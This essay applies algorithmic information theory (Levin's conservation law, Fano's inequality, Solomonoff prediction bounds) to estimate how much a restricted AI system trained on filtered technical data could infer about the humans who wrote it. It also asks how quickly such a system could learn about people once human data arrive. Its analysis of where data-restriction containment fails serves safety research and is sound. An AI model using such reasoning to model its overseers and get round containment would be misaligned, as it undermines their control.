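Mutual information in this form is an average over all the facts and data that the reasoner considered possible. But there is only one human history, and a restricted system sees one particular corpus. Algorithmic mutual information applies to individual objects like these. If x and y are two such objects, written as strings of digits, it is

$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y)$$

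where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. A record of a million coin flips and a copy with heads and tails swapped share about a million bits, because a program for both is barely longer than a program for one. Two separate records of a million flips almost certainly share close to none.

Two very complex objects can therefore share little information. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* quotes Kolmogorov's example of a map, which contains a good deal of information about a region of the earth's surface, although the microscopic structure of its paper and ink is unrelated to that of the ground. But the paper and ink could reveal something about the mapmaker. Similarly, a restricted system's data are about physics and engineering, but they could reveal something about the people who produced them.

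The computer scientist Leonid Levin showed that computation cannot create algorithmic mutual information either. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, compares the attempt to interrogating a witness who knows nothing: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" If f is a computable procedure, then

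$$I(f(x):y) \le I(x:y) + K(f) + c$$

where c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine.

The extra term K(f), which has no counterpart in the data-processing inequality, is needed because a program can itself contain information about y. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints a particular person's name produces output with information about that person, and the name accounts for some of the program's length. A program that removes human references from a corpus also contains information about people in its list of forbidden words, and some of this could survive in the pattern of deletions. The information a program adds is at most about its own length.

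*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves a recent version of the law, called "no information ex nihilo". It limits how much information a program's output can contain about some data, beyond a reasoner's background knowledge. On average, this amount is not much more than the program's length, and not much more than the amount of such information in the program itself. For example, a million-bit program full of chess openings contains almost no information about fingers, so its output would add almost none.

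The paper applies this idea to a reasoner in 1960. With unlimited computation, such a reasoner, or perhaps even Plato, might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. But like many facts about humans, later trends in art, culture and politics could not have been worked out through computation alone, because according to the paper they are chaotic and unpredictable even in principle.

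Levin's law also limits how often random guessing can succeed. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, states the limit for a procedure that adds random output to its data. If the procedure gains d bits of information about y, the average of 2ᵈ is at most a constant that depends on the procedure. The probability of gaining at least 20 bits is therefore at most about one in a million times that constant. Similarly, someone who picks one of a million equally likely answers has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

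Individual observations can also be misleading. Suppose the reasoner in the finger example starts out 90 percent sure that the authors have ten fingers, then sees a table in base eight. If it now considers eight and ten equally likely, its uncertainty has risen from 0.47 bits to one bit. It had given this table only an 18 percent chance, and averaged over both possible tables, its uncertainty falls by 0.21 bits. Algorithmic mutual information is never negative by more than a small constant. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* also proves that if a computable distribution generates both objects, their average algorithmic mutual information equals their probabilistic mutual information, to within about twice the complexity of the distribution.

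Levin's law covers computable procedures, and M is not computable. In principle, an uncomputable procedure could find connections between the technical data and a human fact that no program could. Levin's proposed Independence Postulate is that a sequence from a physical process shares almost no information with a sequence defined by a mathematical property, at most about as many bits as it takes to specify the process and the property. One of his examples pairs the library of all mathematical publications with the set of all true statements of arithmetic shorter than ten billion symbols. If the postulate holds for the record of human history and technical data together, M's uncomputable abilities would reveal almost nothing extra about people. The postulate is not a theorem, but the data-processing inequality doesn't need such an assumption.

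### How often a guess can be right

Suppose a restricted system knows that an engineer was born within a certain two-year period and is trying to guess the minute of birth. Two years contain about 2²⁰ minutes, or roughly a million. If all are equally likely, the uncertainty is 20 bits. Data that carry five bits about the birth time reduce the uncertainty to 15 bits on average.

Fano's inequality converts this remaining uncertainty into a minimum chance of error. Scarlett and Cevher explain it by imagining how someone who has heard the system's guess could find the true answer. They could first ask whether the guess is right, which resolves at most one bit of uncertainty. If it is wrong, they need at most 20 more bits to identify the correct minute. Let P be the probability that the guess is wrong. Then

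$$15 \le 1 + 20P$$

so P is at least 0.7. In general, if a fact has n equally likely values and the data carry I bits about it,

$$P \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 n}$$

An approximate answer is easier. If a guess counts as correct when the true time is within a 1,024-minute window around it (about 17 hours), the system only has to find the right window out of about 1,024. The denominator falls from 20 to 10, and the minimum chance of error from 0.7 to 0.4.

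The inequality also gives a minimum amount of data, since n binary digits carry at most n bits of information about anything. To guess the exact minute with a 10 percent chance of error, a system needs at least 17 binary digits. Any realistic corpus contains far more than that, so its size alone does almost nothing to protect a single fact.

Five bits is an average, and very different leaks can produce it. Suppose the data always narrow the birth time down to 2¹⁵ minutes, about 23 days, and give no further information. The mutual information is five bits, and the system's best guess is right one time in 32,768. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that someone forgot to remove the engineer's birth record, and the data are otherwise uninformative. The mutual information is a quarter of 20 bits, which is again five, but the system can identify the exact minute a quarter of the time, so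 its chance of error is almost exactly 0.75, close to Fano's minimum.

A low average is not very reassuring to a designer who worries about worst cases, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing all 20 bits adds only 0.02 bits to it.

Yes-or-no questions need a more exact version of the inequality, because the simple one gives a negative minimum error rate. Even a small leak can noticeably improve guesses about these questions. A system with no information about an evenly balanced question is right half the time. With 0.01 bits it can be right up to 56 percent of the time, and with 0.1 bits up to 68 percent. The 0.53 bits in the finger example allow 90 percent, which the reasoner achieves by guessing ten whenever it sees base ten.

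Scarlett and Cevher point out that the inequality is also less useful when some answers start out much more likely than others. Suppose that one minute has a prior probability of 1/2 and all the others share the rest equally. The initial uncertainty is only 11 bits, and a system with no data can be right half the time by guessing that minute. With five bits of data, the inequality guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 25 percent. The universal prior is far from even, so M may start with similarly uneven odds for many human facts.

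### How technical data depend on their authors

Technical data can carry information about their authors in many ways.

- Number bases: Counting in tens is evidence for ten fingers. The division of an hour into 60 minutes and a minute into 60 seconds comes from ancient Babylonian arithmetic, so it is evidence about human history.
- Units: In the 1790s French scientists defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, which is why the Earth's circumference is close to a round 40,000 kilometres. The second began as 1/86,400 of a day. Physicists now define it as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a certain radiation from caesium atoms. The atoms determine the frequency, but the number also depends on the length of the second, which people chose.
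- Notation: Abbreviations such as "sin" and "log" are remnants of human languages, and the volt and the hertz are named after people. Variable names and comments in computer code can reveal much more.
- Choice of problems: Compact discs store 44,100 samples of sound per second, enough to reproduce frequencies up to 22,050 hertz. The human ear hears up to about 20,000. Screens mix three colours because most human eyes have three types of colour receptor. An engineer could describe either device without mentioning people, and a good reasoner might still infer a lot about their senses.
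- Instrument ranges: A thermometer that only covers 35 to 42 degrees Celsius suggests that somebody cares about small changes in that range. It is the range of human body temperatures.
- Errors: People who read a dial by eye tend to round to 0 or 5. Typing mistakes often involve neighbouring keys, so they contain evidence about the layout of the keyboard. If a laboratory's measurements stop for two days in every seven, its staff probably have weekends.

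Some of these clues are easy to remove. Designers can convert all quantities to units based on physical constants, replace names with arbitrary symbols and write every number in binary. The choice of problems is much harder to disguise, since a corpus about audio equipment is still about audio equipment after these changes. Even abstract puzzles reveal a little about their designers, and Kumar and Garrabrant add that such puzzles reveal more if the designers adapted them to encode problems that people care about.

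According to Scarlett and Cevher, adding up the information from each source separately gives an upper limit on the leak if the sources are independent of each other once the fact is given. If a thousand papers use base ten because their authors all inherited the same convention, together they reveal no more about fingers than one paper does, and the sum is far too high.

Without that independence, the sum can also be too low. Suppose one file contains a random string of digits and another contains a secret message scrambled with that string. An auditor who examines each file separately would learn nothing about the message, but the two together reveal all of it. Ordinary technical data can have a milder version of this problem. A log of measurements timestamped by an unlabelled clock may reveal little about the staff until another document gives the clock's offset from local time, and then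 the log shows when they slept.

### A leakage budget

A rough calculation can set an upper limit on how much a whole corpus reveals about people. Suppose a technical corpus compresses to two billion bits, or 250 megabytes, and 0.1 percent of this depends on its authors. Both figures are invented for illustration. The corpus can then carry at most two million bits about people.

To see why, let N be the part of the corpus that would be the same whoever had written it, such as the values of physical constants in natural units. Let A be the rest, and let F now stand for all human facts together. The information in the whole corpus is the information in N plus whatever A adds for someone who already has N:

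$$I(F;D) = I(F;N) + I(F;A|N) \le 0 + 2{,}000{,}000$$

N is independent of people by assumption, so the first term is zero. A cannot add more bits than its compressed length. By the data-processing inequality, reasoning about the corpus cannot raise the total above two million bits.

The assumption about N is the weak point. The laws of physics are the same for any author, but someone chose which consequences of those laws to include, and that choice belongs in A. The total is also likely to be very sensitive to the invented percentage. The ceiling is 20 million bits if 1 percent of the corpus depends on its authors, and 200,000 bits if 0.01 percent does.

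Redundancy lowers the ceiling on what the data can reveal, so the calculation starts from the compressed size. Suppose a convention takes 100 bits to describe and appears in a million documents. The raw corpus then contains 100 million bits that depend on the authors' choice. But once a reader has learned the convention from a few documents, the remaining copies are predictable and add almost no information. An ideal compressor would store the convention once and reduce the 100 million bits to little more than 100, plus the bits needed to describe any exceptions. Real compressors miss some regularities, so a calculation based on their output can put the ceiling too high.

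Vereshchagin proves an extreme case of this. An infinite sequence generated by an n-bit program contains at most about n bits of information about anything else. For example, if the shortest program that generates the digits of pi is 500 bits long, all the digits together contain at most about 500 bits of information about people or any other subject.

Two million bits is a ceiling, and M may be able to learn far less than that about any interesting human fact. Much of what depends on the authors is trivial. A writer's choice between two equivalent symbols, or a typing mistake, takes up bits in the corpus but may reveal nothing else about the writer. Different passages can also be evidence for the same few facts. The ceiling applies to all human facts combined, so if most of the bits went to typing mistakes, few would be left for the authors' psychology.

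But a limit this high does not protect any particular fact. Two million bits could settle 100,000 questions of 20 bits each, even though it is probably a tiny fraction of the information in human languages and history. Fano's inequality guarantees that a system will guess the engineer's birth time wrong at least 90 percent of the time only if the data carry no more than one bit about it, which is one two-millionth of the total. Designers who want to hide a specific fact therefore have to show that their data are nearly independent of it, not just limit the total information.

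Generated data could bring the total down much further. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI system trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment, one that a program creates automatically, is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Conservation of information supports this. If the generating program is 10,000 bits long, its output contains at most about 10,000 bits about the people who wrote it, however much data it produces. Random numbers in the program would not raise this limit, except by improbable luck. But 10,000 bits is enough for 500 facts of 20 bits each, and programmers who put their own interests into the environment could reveal a large share of that amount about themselves.

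## How data already seen lower the errors still to come

After a restricted system has read a large technical corpus, its operators might start talking to it, or someone might train it further on ordinary text. Solomonoff's theorem limits M's extra surprisal over the whole stream to K(μ) bits, but it doesn't determine how much of it remains at a given point.

The limit on future errors is easy to calculate when there are only a few hypotheses. In the example with four hypotheses, the digits 0110 raised the true hypothesis's weight from 1/8 to 16/17. From then on, the predictor behaves like a new one that starts with the updated weights, so the limit on future extra surprisal falls from three bits to log₂(17/16), or about 0.09 bits.

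The same rule holds for M, but it is hard to use unless we can relate the updated weight to what the data contain. Chernov and colleagues proved that the extra surprisal still to come is at most K(μ|x), the complexity of μ given the data so far, x, plus a second term. The bound does not hold in general without that second term.

### The theorem and its proof

Let y be any continuation of x, and let ℓ(x) be the length of x. Then

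$$\log_2\frac{\mu(y|x)}{M(y|x)} \le K(\mu|x) + K(\ell(x)) + c$$

where c depends only on the reference machine. The left side is M's extra surprisal on y. The limit holds for every x and every y, however long y is. K(μ|x) only has to cover what is needed to predict from x onwards, so the complexity of the past drops out.

The second term is usually small. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives an upper limit of about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits for the complexity of a whole number n. For n around a billion, the limit is 40 bits.

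A compression argument comes close to proving the theorem, but it gives no finite limit for an endless stream. We can describe the whole stream by describing x, then describing μ given x, then encoding y using μ's probabilities. M's surprisal is close to the length of the shortest such description, which gives almost the right limit, but the difference between the surprisal and that length can grow with the logarithm of the length of y.

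Chernov and colleagues constructed a second predictor, R, and used the fact that M's surprisal exceeds another predictor's by at most that predictor's complexity. R gives the same probabilities as M for the first l symbols, where l is the length of x. It then discards its weights and starts again with x as an extra input, giving each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν|x)). The true environment μ now has weight 2^(−K(μ|x)), so R's extra surprisal on y is at most K(μ|x) bits, by the same argument as in Solomonoff's theorem.

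The program for R is short, except that it has to contain the number l. R's complexity is therefore at most K(l) plus a constant, and

$$M(xy) \ge 2^{-K(l)-c}\,R(xy) \ge 2^{-K(l)-c}\,M(x)\,2^{-K(\mu|x)}\,\mu(y|x)$$

Dividing by M(x) and taking logarithms gives the theorem. R is not computable, because it uses M, but a program can approximate its probabilities from below as closely as one likes. The weighted average in M's exact definition includes all predictors of this kind.

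### A picture repeated for ever

Suppose each symbol in the stream is a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel. A random picture like this has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits. If a source sends the same random picture for ever, K(μ) is also about 6.3 million, so Solomonoff's theorem allows M to guess wrong millions of times. But anyone who had seen the picture a few times would expect to see it again.

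The new theorem agrees with common sense. After one copy, K(μ|x) is only a few bits, because a program just has to repeat its input, and the length of x is 1, so at most a small constant number of bits of extra surprisal remains. Nearly all of M's 6.3 million bits of surprisal came from the first picture, in a single wrong guess. Chernov and colleagues note that interesting pictures are 10 to 100 times less complex than random ones, but Solomonoff's limit would still be very high.

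In another of their examples, the stream starts with a program that computes the digits of pi and continues with the digits themselves. If the program is 500 bits long and cannot be shortened, Solomonoff's limit is about 500 bits. Once M has seen the program, the new limit is about 15 bits plus a constant. The program determines all the digits of pi without containing them. A technical corpus could similarly determine some facts about humans without stating them.

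Rathmanner and Hutter relate the theorem to David Hume's argument that learning from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, because K(μ|x) measures how much the future differs from the past. The limit on future errors is low when the two are alike and approaches K(μ) as they have less in common.

### Why the length of the past matters

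Chernov and colleagues use a simple source to show that the bound needs its length term. The source prints l zeros and then ones forever. When M has seen exactly the l zeros, K(μ|x) is very small, because a short program can count the digits in its input, print that many zeros and then print ones. Without the length term, the bound would therefore allow M almost no further surprisal.

After l zeros, M is almost certain that the next digit will be another zero, because a very short program that prints zeros forever fits the data. A program that switches to ones after l zeros has to contain the number l. M therefore gives the first 1 a probability of about 2^(−K(l)), so its surprisal is about K(l) bits. After that, M soon predicts the ones well.

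K(μ|x) doesn't count the information needed to specify where x ends, because a program that receives x as input is also given its endpoint. M reads the stream one digit at a time, and nothing marks the last zero as different from the earlier zeros.

M gives a higher probability to a break in a pattern when the break's position is a simple number. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a break is therefore more likely under M after exactly a million zeros than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* defends this odd behaviour as not completely absurd, since people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000.

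The same paper describes two ways to give M background knowledge x. One is to put x at the beginning of the stream, as in the theorem. The other is to supply x as a separate input from the start, so that each environment's prior weight depends on its complexity given x. This second method removes the length term, so M's total extra surprisal is at most K(μ|x) plus a constant. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* uses the second method, treating everything a reasoner already has access to as a reference that programs can consult.

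### When the past is untypical

Suppose a fair coin lands heads a million times in a row. M then assigns a probability close to 1 to the source producing only heads, so the first tail will have a surprisal of perhaps 20 bits or more. The complexity of a fair coin is just a few bits, so M's future extra surprisal can exceed K(μ). This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem because, during the run, M had almost a million bits less surprisal than a predictor that gave heads and tails equal probability, and the first tail only slightly reduces that difference.

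Randomness deficiency measures this lead:

$$d_\mu(x) = \log_2\frac{M(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

For a fair coin, the deficiency is roughly the number of bits by which a program can compress the sequence of results. It is small for almost all sequences, but close to a million bits for the run of heads. The probability that an environment produces data of a given length with a deficiency of 20 bits or more is at most about one in a million.

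In the toy example, the fair coin produced 0110, which had a deficiency of 1.09 bits measured against the toy predictor. The next digit could therefore add 4.09 bits of extra surprisal despite the three-bit limit.

In general, M's future extra surprisal is its extra surprisal over the whole stream plus its lead so far, so it is at most K(μ) + d_μ(x). After a million heads, this bound allows a million bits of future extra surprisal, which is far too pessimistic. A better theorem, which Chernov and colleagues trace to the mathematicians Andrei Muchnik and Alexander Shen, replaces the deficiency d_μ(x) with the number of bits needed to describe it. A number around a million takes at most about 29 bits to describe. In their slides on the result, *Complexity Monotone in Conditions and Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov and Hutter call the misleading part of an untypical past "disinformation".

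Chernov and colleagues wanted a limit that used both the deficiency and what the past reveals about the environment. They could not simply add K(μ|x) to the complexity of the deficiency. In the example with l zeros and then ones, both are close to zero just before the switch, and M still has about K(l) bits of surprisal to come. So they defined a new conditional complexity, K\*(μ|x), for which the program reads x from the beginning without being told where x ends. If it produces μ from x, it must also produce μ from any continuation of x. K\* can therefore only fall as more data arrive. The finer limit is

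$$\log_2\frac{\mu(y|x)}{M(y|x)} \le K^*(\mu|x) + K(\lceil d_\mu(x)\rceil) + c$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

In the example with zeros and ones, K\*(μ|x) is about K(l), so the first term now accounts for the extra surprisal at the switch. In other cases the finer limit is much lower than the earlier one. Suppose a source repeats a block of 8 billion zeros followed by a single 1. After the first block, the earlier theorem allows up to about 43 bits of extra surprisal. But the 1 marks the end of the block, so a program can count the zeros without separate information about where the data end, and K\*(μ|x) is close to zero. The deficiency is no lower than about −43 bits, and a number of that size takes only about 10 bits to describe. For typical data, the finer limit doesn't grow with the length of the past.

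### A restricted system that later meets people

We can apply these theorems to a restricted system, although Chernov and colleagues don't discuss one. The example below is our inference from their results, and its figures are invented.

A corpus that excludes people is like the run of zeros. The longer it continues, the more confident M becomes that the stream will stay technical. Suppose the corpus is 8 billion bits long, or one gigabyte, and the data that follow it are about people. The shortest program for the human facts behind those data is 1,000,000 bits long, and the corpus already implies 100,000 of these bits through clues such as units and the choice of problems. K(μ|x) is then about 900,000 bits. The switch from technical to human data adds at most

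$$\log_2(8\times10^9) + 2\log_2\log_2(8\times10^9) \approx 33 + 10 = 43 \text{ bits}$$

M's extra surprisal on the human data is therefore at most about 900,043 bits, plus a constant.

A cost of 43 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in nine trillion that the switch happens exactly where it does. For a real corpus, 43 bits is probably too high, because eight billion is a round number with a short description, and because M assigns more probability to further changes of subject when the corpus has already moved from optics to metallurgy to software.

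Making the corpus longer would hardly help. A thousand times as much technical data would raise the limit for the switch from 43 bits to 54. Removing every clue about people would raise the main term from 900,000 bits to 1,000,000.

If the human data are binary, the limit implies that M's probabilities will be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 31 million digits on average. That is about four megabytes, compared with a corpus of one gigabyte. These errors could be spread over a much longer stream.

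Filtering therefore delays learning about people by at most the number of bits withheld, plus a few bits for the switch. It gives real protection until human data arrive, because no further computation on the corpus can recover the missing 900,000 bits, but it gives no lasting protection after that. If the later data eventually reveal all the facts, M cannot avoid the delay, because predicting those data with much less surprisal would give a description of the facts shorter than the shortest possible one.

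The delay for a single fact can be trivial. If 20 bits about an engineer's time of birth are missing, one sentence can supply them. But the figure of 1,000,000 bits has to cover everything predictable in the later data, including vocabulary, conversational habits and favourite topics, as well as the facts the designers want to hide. Bauwens and Kuznetsov described the same difficulty for labels on films. For ordinary human text, the true figure would probably be far higher.

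Making the corpus actively misleading would help the designers little. Suppose half of all documents in the outside world are about people, but the designers show M a million documents that are all technical. A source that picked documents at random would produce such a selection with a probability of 2 to the power of minus one million. If M treats the documents as a random sample, it will be badly wrong about what comes next. But the randomness deficiency is at most about a million bits, so the selection adds at most about 29 bits to the limit on M's future surprisal. Even if M becomes confident that it will never see documents about people, that confidence won't last long once they appear.

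This assumes that M sees the human data. A system that is only told whether its guesses are right may learn far more slowly. In an example from Chernov and colleagues, a predictor never sees the repeated picture but receives a reward whenever it guesses correctly, so it may have to try almost every possible picture. By the same reasoning, a fact with 20 missing bits could take about a million guesses. If the corpus already implied 10 of those bits, about a thousand would be enough. Operators therefore reveal much less by only marking answers right or wrong than by explaining their corrections.

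### Real models after a switch

A trained neural network only approximates M, and the guarantee can fail at exactly this kind of switch. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves this with a deliberately damaged predictor. After one particular beginning of the stream, to which M gives a very low probability, q, the predictor guesses the next N digits at random. This damage adds at most qN bits to the average loss, because that beginning rarely occurs. But in an environment where it always occurs, the predictor does no better than chance on all N digits.

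With q at one in nine trillion, an average loss of a millionth of a bit allows about 8.8 million random guesses. For a whole corpus followed by a switch, q would be far smaller and N could be far larger. The paper also proves a more reassuring result. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average error stays within a limit that grows with log C and with C times the average loss. This limit doesn't help if switches to human data never occurred in training, because then no finite C is large enough.

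These are worst cases, and real networks can catch up very quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of a corpus that ranked highest for medical content, then trained a language model with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the rest. They then trained it further on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. After only about 100,000 of these tokens, or about one two-hundred-thousandth of its original training data, the model predicted unseen PubMed text as well as one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

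This probably overstates how fast the model learned medicine. Some of the improvement may have come from picking up the style of research articles, and the filtered corpus still contained a good deal of biology. Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger method than filtering, in which they adjusted the model at regular intervals during the original training to make its predictions of medical documents worse. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as after filtering, but still a tiny fraction of the original training.

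An earlier experiment found much slower relearning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. To relearn the subject, the model needed 350 further training steps of 260,000 biology tokens each, or 91 million tokens in total. That is about two-thirds of the biology in the full corpus and roughly 900 times the figure for PubMed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models, texts and training methods all differed. But they suggest that the number of tokens withheld is a poor guide to how long a real system will take to catch up.

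Filtering training data can have a large effect as long as the model has no access to the removed data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, with the filtered model matching an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. One reason may be that short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

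## Whether facts about humans could be computed from the laws of physics

Conservation of information limits what M can learn from its data, but M also starts with a prior, which might already favour the truth about people. If the laws of physics made ten fingers almost inevitable in any species that builds laboratories, M could work out that people have ten fingers without any evidence about them.

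Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" is based on an argument of this kind. The laws of physics seem to have a short description, and an ideal reasoner would soon infer them from a restricted system's technical data. It could then simulate every simple universe from its beginning, search for creatures that would have written the data, and learn their anatomy and history from the simulation. This would take an astronomical amount of computation, but M has no computational limit.

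The premise that the laws of physics have a short description is plausible. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guesses that a program for the known laws of particle physics and gravity would fill about ten pages (20,000 characters, or 160,000 bits), and he suspects that the shortest program is only a tenth as long. The physicist James Hartle, in *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*, estimates at most 10 or 20 megabytes, including the textbooks that a student needs to understand the equations.

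### Laws, address and reading rule

A program that computes a human fact in this way has to simulate the universe, find humans in it and read off the fact. Therefore

$$K(\text{fact}) \le K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{address}) + K(\text{rule}) + c$$

where the laws include the initial conditions, the address is the location of humans in the simulated universe, and c is a small constant for joining the parts.

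The address matters because a very short program can output everything and still be useless. Hutter's example is a program that writes out the whole numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. The output contains every finite string of binary digits, including a complete record of our universe, but specifying the position of that record takes about as many bits as the record itself. Hutter therefore compares theories by their total length, including the bits needed to specify the observer's location.

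Specifying a location within the visible universe takes few bits. Hutter numbers the stars in order of creation and estimates that about 3 × 10²² have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. About 37 of these select one star from the 10¹¹ in a galaxy, about as many again select the galaxy, and the remaining bit or two covers earlier generations of stars. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more bits. Copernicus's theory needed these extra bits because it no longer put the Earth in a special place, but its simpler astronomy saved far more. Picking out one person from seven billion takes another 33 bits, for a total of 111.

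The rule for extracting the fact from the simulation could easily be longer than the address, because the simulation gives the positions of particles on a planet, and the rule has to identify which particles form a hand and count its fingers.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, because a program that doesn't use the laws of physics may be shorter. For a single fact, a program that goes through the laws is far longer than necessary. Once the question is known, a program can output the answer "ten" in a few bits without simulating the universe from the big bang. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, an online reference page, compares the Earth in a multiverse to one play in a library of all possible books. A short program can generate the whole library, but a program for *Romeo and Juliet* alone needs many more bits. A reader's comment below the page correctly objects that the shortest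 program for the play need not go through the library, and the same objection applies to programs for facts about humans.

The laws become useful when there are many facts to explain. Suppose, using two invented figures, that a large collection of human facts takes a million bits to write down directly, and that a 10,000-bit rule could extract them all from a simulation. M has already learned the laws from its technical data, so it would need only the rule and the 78 bits that locate the Earth. Designers who thought they were withholding a million bits would be withholding about 10,000. This assumes that the laws and the Earth's location determine everything that has happened there.

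### What chance adds to the address

In classical physics, facts about humans could be computed from the laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe. But Hartle points out that this initial state would probably have to be as detailed as a description of the universe today, so a program that computed those facts this way would not be short. Quantum mechanics allows a much simpler initial condition, and the one Stephen Hawking proposed takes about 45 keystrokes to type. However, the laws then give only probabilities for most of what follows. Hartle says that even a complete theory would probably give the London stock market a 50 percent chance of rising tomorrow.

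An event with probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits to the address, because the program has to specify that it happened. Chance events are everywhere if *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) is right that all the probabilities people successfully use in practice come from microscopic quantum fluctuations, often amplified to everyday scales.

A program that reproduced the Earth's exact history would have to specify the outcome of every chance event, which would make it much longer than a program that listed the facts about humans. For example, about 37 billion atoms decay each second in one gram of radium, and listing which ones would take far more than 37 billion bits. A human genome contains only about six billion bits.

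A better program uses the laws to calculate how probable each answer is, and then specifies the right one. Let P be the probability of the true answer, given the laws and the location. Then

$$K(\text{fact}) \le K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{address}) + K(\text{rule}) + \log_2\frac{1}{P} + c$$

where the address now covers only the location. Hutter adds the same kind of term to his measure for theories that involve chance. He notes that quantum randomness makes it huge for a theory that has to account for every observation. For one fact it can be small. If one in eight histories of the Earth would have led to a technological species with ten fingers, chance adds three bits to the cost of that fact, however many atoms have decayed since.

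Many facts about humans also depend on the same chance events. Gell-Mann called a chance event with many lasting consequences a "frozen accident". *Acanthostega*, an early four-limbed animal, had eight digits on each front limb. Its relatives evolved to have five, and their descendants inherited that number, so a program has to specify the accident only once for all the people who have ever lived. According to Hartle, biology, psychology and human history are consistent with the fundamental laws but do not follow from them, because they depend on such accidents.

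Other accidents are independent, so the bits needed to specify them add up. Suppose a language has 10,000 root words, and chance determined 20 bits of the sound of each. Specifying the vocabulary then takes 200,000 bits, and no knowledge of physics can reduce that number. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) describes a measure of complexity, due to Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, that counts only the bits needed to describe a thing's regularities. It is low for both perfectly regular and perfectly random things. It is high for things that took both deterministic processes and many historical accidents to produce, which surely include people.

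### A simple universe with complicated branches

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, argues that the universe as a whole may contain no accidents. He assumes that the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, always holds, and that the universe's state just after the big bang was simple to describe. The uncertainty principle does not allow that state to be perfectly uniform, so it was a superposition, or combination, of slightly different arrangements of matter. Gravity and other chaotic processes amplified the differences, so the universe is now a superposition of very different states, including one in which the Earth formed a metre further north. Contact with their surroundings keeps observers from seeing more than one of these states, or branches, a process known as decoherence.

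The Schrödinger equation is deterministic, so a program that contains it and the initial state can compute the entire superposition. The superposition therefore has almost no complexity, but a single branch can be enormously complex. In Tegmark's example, a physicist called Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down. Every sequence of results occurs in some branch, so very few bits are enough to describe all of them together, but it takes about n bits to describe the sequence that one Angélica records.

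Tegmark's simple universe doesn't reduce the information M needs to learn facts about humans, because M's data come from one branch. M could compute every branch and still not know which one contained the people who wrote its data. Tegmark acknowledges that his argument fails if measurements really collapse the superposition to one outcome, because each of Angélica's measurements would then add a bit to the description of the universe itself. The difference hardly matters for M. If n fifty-fifty accidents separate our history from the others, M needs the same n bits whether they describe the universe or specify a branch.

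In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2001) objects that physics deals with the information observers find in their own branch, however complex the total is. This seems right for M's purposes too. He also objects that Tegmark needs the branches to be completely separate, since correlations between them could contain a great deal of information. Ćirković cites a proposed experiment that would use a trapped ion to detect one branch from another.

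Ćirković also objected that black holes might destroy information when they evaporate, as Hawking had proposed, which would break the determinism that Tegmark relies on. He thought that the alternatives, that the information escapes in the radiation or stays in a tiny remnant, both had serious problems. Hawking gave up his proposal in 2004, so this objection is weaker now.

Ćirković's last objection is that the theory is extremely reductionist. It implies that every detail of a Bruegel painting or a Beatles song was already present in the initial state, though not in a form anyone could extract. He bases the objection on the poor record of earlier theories that tried to reduce everything to very little, and admits that this is not an argument from physics.

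Ćirković concludes that these points make Tegmark's hypothesis less probable, but he also defends it in two ways. First, the existence of something very complicated, such as a rabbit, cannot refute the hypothesis, because the rabbit is only part of one branch. Second, even if the Schrödinger equation needs correcting, the whole would stay simple as long as the corrected law was still deterministic.

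### If the accidents are not really random

The case that facts about humans could be computed from the laws of physics would be much stronger if quantum events only looked random. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* suggests that a short program, like the pseudorandom number generator in an ordinary computer, might determine their outcomes. Every mutation and every stock market rise would then follow from the same short program as the laws. Hartle's *Sources of Predictability* accepts this as a logical possibility, including for the course of human history. According to Chaitin's *On the intelligibility of the universe*, simulated randomness would leave the world simple, without the infinite complexity that true randomness brings.

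In such a universe, the most revealing item in a technical corpus might be a raw log of radioactive decays. Suppose the generator takes 1,000 bits to describe, including how it assigns numbers to events. By Solomonoff's theorem, M would have at most about 1,000 bits of extra surprisal on the log, and after that it would predict the decays almost perfectly. It could then simulate our actual history. To learn about us, it would need only a location in that history and a rule for reading the simulation, even if the corpus never mentioned people.

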